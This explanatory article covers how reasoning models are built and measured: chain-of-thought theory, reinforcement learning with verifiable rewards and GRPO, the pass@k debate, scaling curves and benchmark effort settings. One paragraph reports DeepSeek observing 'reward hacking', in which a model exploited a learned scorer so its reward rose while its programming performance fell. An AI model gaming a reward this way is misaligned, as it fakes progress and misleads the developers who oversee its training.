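# How well reasoning models handle multi-step tasks, and how fast they are improving

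## What a reasoning model is and how its performance is measured

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long series of intermediate steps before giving a final answer. These steps are called a chain of thought, and developers usually call writing them "thinking". OpenAI released the first widely available model of this kind in September 2024, and by late 2025 all the major developers were training their general-purpose models in much the same way.

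### One token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, written $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n)$, where $\theta$ stands for the numbers set by training. To generate text, such as an essay or a proof, the software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. $\theta$ is mostly determined in pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text.

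Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks built as a stack of layers. A model uses the same number of layers for a trivial question as for a very hard one. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to wait for a later layer. A model that must answer immediately can therefore do only about as many calculations in a row as it has layers.

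Written steps loosen that limit, because every token the model writes becomes input to the next run. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of fixed depth that writes $T$ intermediate tokens can compute anything a circuit of $T$ simple logic gates can. Without those tokens, it can solve only a narrow class of problems that parallel circuits of fixed depth can also solve. They then trained transformers on four artificial tasks. The models needed no written steps for modular addition, which a machine can do in parallel. The other three tasks (composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating a logic circuit) seem to require one operation after another. On these, models that answered directly needed very many layers or failed, while models that wrote steps succeeded with few layers.

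The chain also has to be long enough. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a chain adds little if its length grows with the logarithm of the input length, but adds real power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input length. For an input of 1,000 tokens, those chains would have about ten steps and about a thousand steps, respectively. These results concern what some setting of $\theta$ could do, and training may never find that setting.

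*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the effect with this problem: a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more, so how many does it have?

- Answered directly: 27, which is wrong.
- Answered in steps: 23 − 20 = 3 apples left after lunch, then 3 + 6 = 9, which is right.

Two operations are far fewer than the layers of a large model, so a lack of depth can hardly be the whole reason for the 27. As a control, Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots in place of the steps. It did about as well as with no steps, so extra tokens alone don't explain the benefit of writing steps. A dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it carries no partial result forward. Writing the steps after the answer did not help either. Writing only an equation helped on problems of one or two steps,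 but not much on harder word problems, where most of the difficulty is in turning the story into an equation.

### From prompting to training

Wei and colleagues got these results without changing the model. They put eight worked examples, with the steps written out, before each question, and the model continued in the same style. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, this more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models, from OpenAI and Google. The method helped little or not at all on single-step problems. Models much smaller than about 100 billion parameters (the numbers in $\theta$) wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than before.

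Nye and colleagues had already got models to write intermediate computations on "scratchpads", mainly for work with programs, according to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). In 2022, Kojima and colleagues found that telling a model to think step by step helps even without worked examples. Li and colleagues took this to suggest that the form of the steps matters at least as much as their content.

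All of this relied on whatever skill at step-by-step writing models happened to pick up in pre-training. OpenAI then trained for that skill directly. On 12 September 2024 it released o1-preview in ChatGPT and to outside developers, the first of a series designed to spend longer on a problem before responding (OpenAI, 2024). The company had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training adjusts it towards the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, calls o1 the world's first reasoning model and distinguishes two contributors to its results, the training and the inference compute. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while answering, which grows with the number of tokens it writes.

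OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought and showed users a summary. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental forerunner that was rewarded for correct final answers in the required format and had no human-written reasoning to imitate. Its responses grew steadily longer during training, though it was not rewarded for length.

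By late 2025, developers were training all major general-purpose models with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025). The three lead the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review backed by 30 countries, and they described reasoning models as having gone from a novelty to background infrastructure within the year.

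For a while, reasoning was optional in some models. Microsoft's developer documentation, *ReasoningEffort type*, states that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did no reasoning unless a developer asked for it. Several of the strongest 2026 models do not allow reasoning to be turned off. Users cannot disable thinking in Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as not accepting "none" as a setting. The technology site TecAdmin (2026) reports the same of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released on 17 November. Some smaller or older relatives, such as GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, still accept "none". Even where thinking is always on, the amount in Anthropic's models varies with the request and may be slight on an easy one. Still, the term "reasoning model" now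 describes nearly all the leading models rather than a separate class among them.

### What goes into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA Diamond, for instance, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics at about the level of a doctoral student. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, with 15 problems per exam, that evaluators also use as a benchmark.

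The simplest measure is single-attempt accuracy (pass@1), the share of tasks a model gets right when it answers each one once. Because models pick tokens partly at random, the same model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Evaluators with the budget for it therefore average over several runs. For example, Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond.

Another measure is majority vote, in which the evaluator draws many answers to each question and counts the most common one as the model's answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which tested the method on step-by-step prompting, used 40 answers per question. The choice of measure can change the score a lot. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 scores 74% on the 2024 AIME with a single attempt, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned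 scoring function picks from 1,000 attempts. On GPQA Diamond, voting barely changed the overall result (77.3% to 78.0%) and slightly lowered the score on the biology questions. This is roughly what one would expect, because a vote helps when the right answer is the most common one but can't correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time.

Those AIME figures are for o1, which was not yet available. The model people could use that day, o1-preview, scored 44.6% on a single attempt.

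Scores also depend on the harness (some evaluators say "scaffold"), the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. The harness hardly matters for a multiple-choice test, but it matters a great deal when the model has to repair software. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness shifted scores on one popular coding benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. A standard harness makes models comparable, while one built for a single model comes closer to showing the most that model can do but risks tuning the software to the test. The test computer's memory limit can also affect scores. Anthropic ran one benchmark of computer tasks under six different resource settings after noticing that a momentary spike in memory use could shut down a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

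A reasoning model's effort setting controls how much it thinks before it answers. GPT-6.1 Sol has five levels, from "low" to "max". In Anthropic's coding tool, the setting also affects how many files the model reads, how much it checks and how far it goes before coming back to the user, as Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains. The default is "high" for Claude Fable 5.2 and "medium" for Claude Opus 5.5, so comparing them at their defaults also compares two levels of effort. When Epoch AI combines benchmarks into an overall index, it uses each model's best score across settings. This is a sensible way to estimate the upper end of what a model can do, but a poor guide to what a user gets by default.

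A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. GSM8K was considered challenging in January 2022, but by September 2024 OpenAI was describing it and the harder MATH set as no longer useful for telling models apart. The highest achievable score can also be well below 100%, because tests contain mistakes. Epoch AI estimates that the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, has an error rate of 40% or more, and rescales scores on it to account for this.

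A model's score depends partly on who runs the test. A developer testing its own model chooses the harness, the effort setting, the number of attempts and which results to publish. An independent evaluator ideally treats every model alike. Their scores can differ widely. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in test settings.

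A later comparison by Epoch AI is more reassuring. It compared the published GPQA Diamond scores of eight leading models, one per developer, with its own runs and found no statistically significant difference for any of them. The check was not very sensitive, because with standard errors of 2 to 3 points it could only detect differences of about 4 to 6 points or more. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch's, by between 0.4 and 2.8 points. There is therefore no sign of gross inflation on this test, but a small bias in the developers' favour remains possible. The result may not hold for tests with tools, where developers can adjust far more in the harness.

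Independent scores can also be unreliable. Outside evaluators often access open models through hosting companies, and Epoch found that some of these companies cut answers short or returned errors, especially with new models. A low independent score in the first days after a release may therefore be due more to the hosting than to the model.

### Three meanings of "multi-step"

People use "multi-step performance" for three different abilities, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

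One kind of multi-step task is solving a single hard problem, such as the last question on an AIME paper. The hard part is finding a route to the answer. Only the final answer is scored, so false starts do no lasting harm as long as the model notices them. OpenAI says that o1 learned in training to correct its mistakes and to try another approach when the current one fails.

Multi-step tasks can also require a model to carry out many simple steps without a mistake. Wei and colleagues tested this with a toy task in which a coin starts heads up, some of the people named flip it and others do not, and the model has to say which side is up at the end. Each step is easy, but even in a list of a hundred people, one miscounted flip reverses the answer. Success depends on step accuracy, the probability that the model carries out any one step correctly. Small mistakes were already a large part of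 the problem in 2022. When Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions to GSM8K problems by LaMDA, a Google model, they judged 46% of them almost correct, with flaws such as an arithmetic error or one missing step.

The last is completing a long task with tools, for example finding and fixing a fault in a large program. The model runs commands, reads the results and adjusts its approach, so much of the text it works from comes from outside the model and can be unpredictable. Performance depends on finding a workable approach, avoiding mistakes and the harness used. Evaluators usually express the length of such tasks as the time a skilled person would need.

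Models that score well on hard questions can still do poorly on multi-step tasks. In their 2025 article, Bengio and colleagues reported that the leading models scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond but below 40% on realistic workplace tests such as simulated customer service.

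## How reinforcement learning trains a model to reason in steps

Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue any text but has not been trained to get answers right. Developers of reasoning models add that training in a later stage, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks the model's answers, so nobody has to write out a good chain of thought for the model to copy.

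### One training round

In each round of training, the model writes several attempts at a question. The attempts differ because the model chooses tokens with some randomness. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt and assigns a reward, usually 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the tokens in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse attempts less probable. The next round starts from the adjusted model.

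The method of checking an answer depends on the subject. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a maths answer has to appear in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule can compare it with the reference answer, and code has to pass tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, also lists constraint satisfaction, proof validity and simulator scores as possible signals. These checks are mostly based on the outcome, not on how the model reached it. For example, DeepSeek's 22,000 science questions were multiple choice with four to eight options, so a model guessing at random would get the full reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

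For tasks such as writing, where no rule can check the answer, developers can train a second network to score responses, but the model being trained can learn to exploit that network's flaws. DeepSeek observed this "reward hacking" when it used a learned scorer for helpfulness. The reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell. For reasoning problems, DeepSeek used only rules to score answers.

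DeepSeek's training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), judges each attempt against the other attempts at the same question. If a group of $G$ attempts earns rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely.

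Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$.

- Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73.
- Each wrong attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

If only 1 of the 8 is correct, its advantage rises to about +2.65, and if 7 are correct, each gets only about +0.38. Training therefore reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rarer.

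Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the method doesn't identify which step was decisive. If a correct attempt contains a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour too. The method works only because the model makes a very large number of attempts. Steps that tend to lead to wrong answers appear more often in failed attempts, so on average training makes them less likely.

The full objective that training maximises is

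$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of attempt $i$ under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Once a successful attempt has become $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely, the clip stops that sample from pushing its probability higher. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, which let the model drift far from its starting point over the whole run. Several later large-scale recipes drop the penalty, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

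While GRPO compares answers within a group, an older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the reward from a partly written answer. DeepSeek argues that this prediction is especially hard for long chains of thought, because the model may later retract what it has written. In DeepSeek's test on MATH problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual setting but nearly matched it after tuning, so GRPO's main benefit is that it takes less compute and needs less tuning.

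### Why problems out of reach teach nothing

Now suppose all 8 attempts fail. The mean is 0, so every numerator in the advantage formula is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then 0, and the question contributes nothing to the update, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The same happens when all 8 succeed, though the model then has little left to learn from the question.

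Even when a problem is only fairly hard, a group of attempts often gives no signal because all of them fail. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average, all attempts will fail in 92% of groups of 8 and 85% of groups of 16. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, more than 99.8% of groups of 16 give no signal.

A problem that is out of reach early in the run may become solvable later, because training on easier problems changes the same $\theta$ and the skills involved may overlap. A problem that the model never solves in the first week of training may yield an occasional success in the second, and from then on it contributes to learning. The choice of problems is important because most of the computing power spent on attempts is wasted if the problems are too easy or too hard.

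### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best documented early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, which DeepSeek described in January 2025. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions, so comparing the model before and after training isolates the effect of reinforcement learning unusually well.

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token. In each training step, the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. The run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues estimate that this was 3.75% of the computing power used for pre-training.

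Over the training run, single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking a majority vote across attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. That year's two exams have only 30 problems in total, so each is worth 3.3 points, but sampling noise can't explain a rise of 62 points. On the MATH benchmark, accuracy on the hardest of five difficulty levels rose from about 55% to 90%. Accuracy on the easier levels reached 90% or more early in training and stayed there.

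DeepSeek filtered its training data for passages that shared word sequences with test questions, but concedes that such a filter misses paraphrases, so the model could still have seen some of the answers. A Chinese mathematics olympiad held after the base model's training data cutoff is a better test. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base, so most of the gain is very unlikely to come from memorisation.

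During training, the chains of thought grew to thousands of tokens, probably because longer attempts succeeded more often and so earned higher advantages. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

DeepSeek presents the sudden rise in the model's use of "wait" as an "aha moment" in which the model learned to rethink. Some of the rise may have come from a higher length limit, which gave the model more room to rethink. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it reports that accuracy and length both jumped at that point.

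R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To fix this in R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples. This reduced accuracy, and the fine-tuned model scored only 59.0% on the 2024 AIME. A round of reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished R1 scored 79.8%. The rise from 59.0% to 74.0% is a useful partial replication of R1-Zero's gain from reinforcement learning, because it started from a different model.

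Later open reports mostly add engineering improvements. Khatri and colleagues compare DeepSeek's recipe with three others from 2025: DAPO, Magistral (from the French company Mistral) and MiniMax-M1 (from the Chinese company MiniMax). DAPO raises the upper clipping limit, which helps keep the attempts varied. Magistral's system keeps generating attempts while training updates the model, so fewer chips sit idle. MiniMax found that the software that writes attempts and the software that trains on them computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, and fixed this with more precise arithmetic in the last layer. When Khatri and colleagues adopted this fix, their estimate of the highest pass rate their training could reach rose from 52% to 61%.

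### New ability or greater reliability

If a model learns only from attempts that already succeed now and then, perhaps training just makes it do more often what it could already do. Researchers have argued about this since early 2025, mostly using a measure called pass@k: the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ per attempt, the expected value is $1 - (1-p)^k$. In practice, evaluators draw a larger number $n$ of attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate

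$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Two models can rank differently depending on the number of attempts, $k$. For example, a base model might have a 1% chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt, while a trained model has a 50% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 25% of the set on average and the base model solves 1%. With 256 attempts, the base model solves about 92% and the trained model solves 50%.

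Real models show a milder version of this pattern. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, and made similar comparisons on code and visual problems. The trained models led at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them at large $k$. On one set of science and maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at $k = 128$. In a separate run, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

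Yue and colleagues also found that the base model was already likely to write the trained model's solutions. They conclude that current training doesn't produce fundamentally new reasoning and that the base model limits what the trained model can solve. I think the pass@k curves are stronger evidence, since they measured the solutions' probabilities on only two AIME problems.

One objection is that a large $k$ rewards lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 uniformly random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues have two decent replies. They read the models' solutions to the hardest problems the models solved, and found at least one sound chain of thought for most of those problems. They also saw the same pattern on programming problems, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every test.

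More fundamentally, "already able" has no precise meaning, because a language model gives every possible text some probability and would eventually write any proof given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and consider only practical values of $k$. The dispute is therefore about how unlikely a solution can be before training and still become routine afterwards.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied where reinforcement learning's gains come from. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and tested it on 120 AIME problems. They also built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text but uses the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differ.

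| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead lasts up to 64 attempts and is gone by 256, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The hybrid takes only about 4% of its tokens from the trained model, yet in Zhang and colleagues' main run it recovered 90.5% of the single-attempt gain (95% interval 77% to 109%). The trained model's contribution is still substantial, because each token taken from it changes everything the base model writes afterward, and the hybrid's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

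Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered 35% of the gain. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. About three quarters of the borrowed tokens in a sample of successful answers were ordinary changes of wording. So the rise of "wait" in R1-Zero is probably more a sign of improved reasoning than its cause. The benefit seems to come from doubting a step at the right moment, which a fixed rule can't reproduce.

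The hybrid also did better than the trained model at 256 attempts, so the loss of variety that comes with this training doesn't seem necessary for accuracy. The hybrid's lead over the base model is less certain, because the 95% interval includes zero. Zhang and colleagues caution that these results don't show that training creates solutions the base model could not reach.

Several researchers reply that the experiments stopped too early. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes this case, and Cai and colleagues cite it for the view that longer, carefully controlled training can extend what a model can solve. ProRL's run lasted around 2,100 steps, judging by Khatri and colleagues' description of their own 7,400-step run as 3.5 times as long. One of the coding models that Yue and colleagues tested had 832 steps of training, and Zhang and colleagues used a checkpoint from step 460. Steps differ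 in size between runs, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change the result, but pass@256 fell as training went on in their experiments, so running the same recipe for longer may not help.

Cai and colleagues tried changing the training method instead. They first made 256 attempts at each problem to find those a model could barely solve or could not quite solve. A stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 of these problems, and they fine-tuned the weaker model on those solutions before applying standard reinforcement learning. They repeated this cycle three times. Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while standard reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

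That result shows the limit can move, but it doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone, because some of the new ability came from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's written reasoning, improves pass@k at every $k$ they tested.

DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero's base model also fits the view that reinforcement learning builds on abilities a model already has. The pre-training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so it already included plenty of worked reasoning. DeepSeek says this data let the base model produce plausible candidate solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

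Short reinforcement learning runs on small models seem mostly to make them more reliable at producing solutions they could already find. It is still unclear whether long runs on very large models do more, since the models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters. The distinction between improving reliability and adding new abilities also matters less in practice than it might seem. A correct answer that turns up once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't recognise it. When one failed step can ruin a long task, a more reliable model can also finish tasks that it previously could not.

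### Returns to more training

Khatri and colleagues wanted to know whether the results of a long run are predictable from its early stages. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. They found that the pass rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0) \times \frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

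$R_C$ is the pass rate after training with an amount $C$ of computing power, and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. $A$, which earlier stood for the advantage of an attempt, is here the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computing power needed to reach half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

The formula implies steeply diminishing returns near the ceiling. With $B = 1$, for instance, a run needs 9 times $C_{\text{mid}}$ to reach 90% of the possible gain and 99 times $C_{\text{mid}}$ to reach 99%, so the last 9 percentage points take ten times as much compute as the first 90.

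To test the formula, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicted the rest, up to 100,000. The results followed the prediction closely. This is encouraging, but doubling the compute is a short extrapolation when developers increase theirs by factors of ten. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3.

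Different recipes also have different ceilings. The choice of objective and the precision fix changed $A$ considerably, while the order of the problems and the way advantages were normalised mainly changed how quickly a run approached it. Some methods that looked better in short runs were worse in long ones, so researchers can misjudge a method from small experiments unless they fit the whole curve. Each ceiling applies to a fixed model and set of problems. A larger model in the same study had a higher ceiling, so a flattening curve doesn't mean that reinforcement learning in general can't bring further improvement.

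Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, varied the size of the model instead. They trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, on 50,000 mathematics problems. They describe the error rate $L$, the share of held-out problems that a model gets wrong, with a power law:

$$\log L = -k(N) \log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

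$N$ is the number of parameters, $E(N)$ sets the starting level, and $k(N)$ measures how efficiently a model of that size learns. If $k$ were 0.1, ten times the computing power would cut the error rate by about a fifth, say from 50% to 40%. Larger models have a higher $k$, but it approaches a maximum, $K_{\max}$, and the improvement slows beyond 32 billion parameters. When computing power was limited, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion-parameter one because each training step needed less computation, which allowed more steps.

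In very long runs, errors keep shrinking towards zero under the power law but level off at $1 - A$ under the sigmoid. The two curves can look much alike over a limited range, and Tan and colleagues worked with far smaller budgets. Khatri and colleagues also tried power laws and found the sigmoid fits more stable, so the sigmoid is probably the better guide to long runs on a fixed set of problems. Neither formula shows whether the same money would be better spent on inference compute, a comparison that the philosopher Toby Ord has made.

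Tan and colleagues also found that training repeatedly on a small set of good problems worked almost as well as training on a larger set. The number of training steps mattered more than the number of different problems. A shortage of checkable problems is therefore less of an obstacle than one might expect, at least at this scale.

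## How much thinking before answering adds

Running the same model with its thinking turned off and then on is a better test of how much thinking adds than comparing an old model with a new one. Successive models usually also differ in data, size and training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of thinking.

### One model in three modes

DeepSeek published such a comparison for its V4 models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash each have three modes. In Non-think mode, the model answers directly. In Think High, it writes a chain of thought first. In Think Max, it writes a longer one and is given an extra instruction to spell out every step and test every assumption. DeepSeek trained separate models for these modes by reinforcement learning, with a weaker penalty on length for Max, and then trained a single model to reproduce their behaviour. The three columns below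 therefore come from one set of parameters, and show DeepSeek's own scores for V4-Pro, in per cent.

| Test | Task | Non-think | Think High | Think Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 | School competition maths | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| Apex | Very hard competition maths | 0.4 | 27.4 | 38.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 7.7 | 34.5 | 37.7 |
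| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 56.8 | 89.8 | 93.5 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | Short factual questions | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |
| CorpusQA 1M | Questions about very long texts | 35.6 | 56.5 | 62.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tasks on a command line | 59.1 | 63.3 | 67.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 |
| Toolathlon | Tasks with many software tools | 46.3 | 49.0 | 51.8 |

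Thinking tripled the HMMT score but added only about 6 or 7 points on SWE-bench Verified. On most of these tests, turning thinking on helped far more than extending it. Apex is a partial exception, because Max scored 10.9 points higher than High. Its problems are so hard that V4-Pro solved almost none of them without thinking.

Thinking can make up for a model's smaller size when the answer can be worked out, but it can't supply facts the model never learned. At Think High, V4-Flash scored 87.4% on GPQA Diamond, well above the larger V4-Pro without thinking. On SimpleQA-Verified, which tests factual recall, V4-Flash scored only 34.1% even at Max, while V4-Pro scored 45.0% without thinking.

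The gains on the maths problems are hard to interpret exactly. DeepSeek's maths prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning even in Non-think mode, so V4-Pro could still work through a problem in its visible answer. The measured gain is therefore smaller than the gain over answering with no written steps. But DeepSeek also limited the context window (the space for question and answer together) to 8,000 tokens in Non-think mode, compared with 128,000 in High and 384,000 in Max. Some Non-think answers may have run out of room, which would exaggerate the gain.

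Non-think mode also had its own reinforcement learning, so the comparison measures only what the tokens written before the answer add. It leaves out whatever the training added to all three modes.

### What a model still does with thinking off

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight 2026 models at various effort settings, keeping the prompts and harness fixed for each model and benchmark. On the 2026 AIME, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 79.7% with thinking off, while GPT-5.6 Terra scored 7.3%. At the highest setting tested, they scored 97.3% and 97.0%. The gap with thinking off is more likely to arise because Claude Sonnet 5 writes out its working in the visible answer, and Terra mostly doesn't, than because Terra is that much worse at mathematics. If so, a large gain from turning thinking on may only mean that a model writes very little when it is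 off.

*Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) compares a reasoning model with a chat model, with and without written steps, on logic tasks of increasing size. The reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, stayed close to perfect as the tasks grew. The chat model, DeepSeek V3, did well on most tasks when it could write steps in its answer, but got worse on larger tasks involving "exclusive or". When V3 had to give only the answer, it failed almost immediately as the tasks grew. On these tasks, ordinary written steps account for much of the difference between R1 and V3 answering immediately.

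Tools give a model another place to put intermediate steps. Sun and colleagues found that agentic tasks GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort setting took an average of 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. Each call adds a command and its result to the text the model works from. This probably helps explain why turning off thinking lowers V4-Pro's score so much less on Terminal-Bench than on HMMT.

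### Answering at once

*Think Fast* (June 2026) measures what models can do without thinking before they answer. It covers more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks and reports the results as time horizons. GPT-5.5 has a 50% time horizon of about 3 minutes without thinking, which means it has a roughly even chance of correctly answering a question that takes a skilled person 3 minutes.

The no-thinking horizon doubled every 373 days. At that rate, it would take more than four years to grow from 3 minutes to an hour. Each model's fixed number of layers may explain this slow growth, though the trend alone doesn't prove it.

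In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a similar estimate for mathematics alone. He put the no-thinking horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 3.5 minutes, with a doubling time of about nine months. He had Claude Opus 4.5 estimate how long the problems would take people, rather than timing people on them. If those estimates were all too long by the same factor, the horizon would also be too long, but the doubling time would not change.

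The evaluation organisation METR measures horizons of many hours for recent models that think and use tools. Dividing those hours by 3 minutes would overstate the effect of thinking, because METR's tasks are mostly software work, in which a model can run code, see an error and try again. These chances to recover would lengthen the horizon even without thinking beforehand.

The time a person needs also reflects different kinds of difficulty in the two sets of tasks. A person may need 3 minutes for a benchmark question because they have to recall an obscure fact, which a model may produce at once, while an hour of software work usually contains many steps that depend on each other. A fair estimate of what thinking adds would need both kinds of measurement on the same tasks, with the same tools.

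### Thinking measured in training compute

Epoch AI took a different approach in 2025 and asked how much more pre-training a model without reasoning training would need to match a reasoning model. It calls the answer the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit an S-shaped curve $f$ that predicts a benchmark score from pre-training compute.
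2. Use the curve to find the compute that would give the reasoning model's score, $s$.
3. Divide that by $C$, the compute used to train the counterpart without reasoning training.

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{f^{-1}(s)}{C}$$

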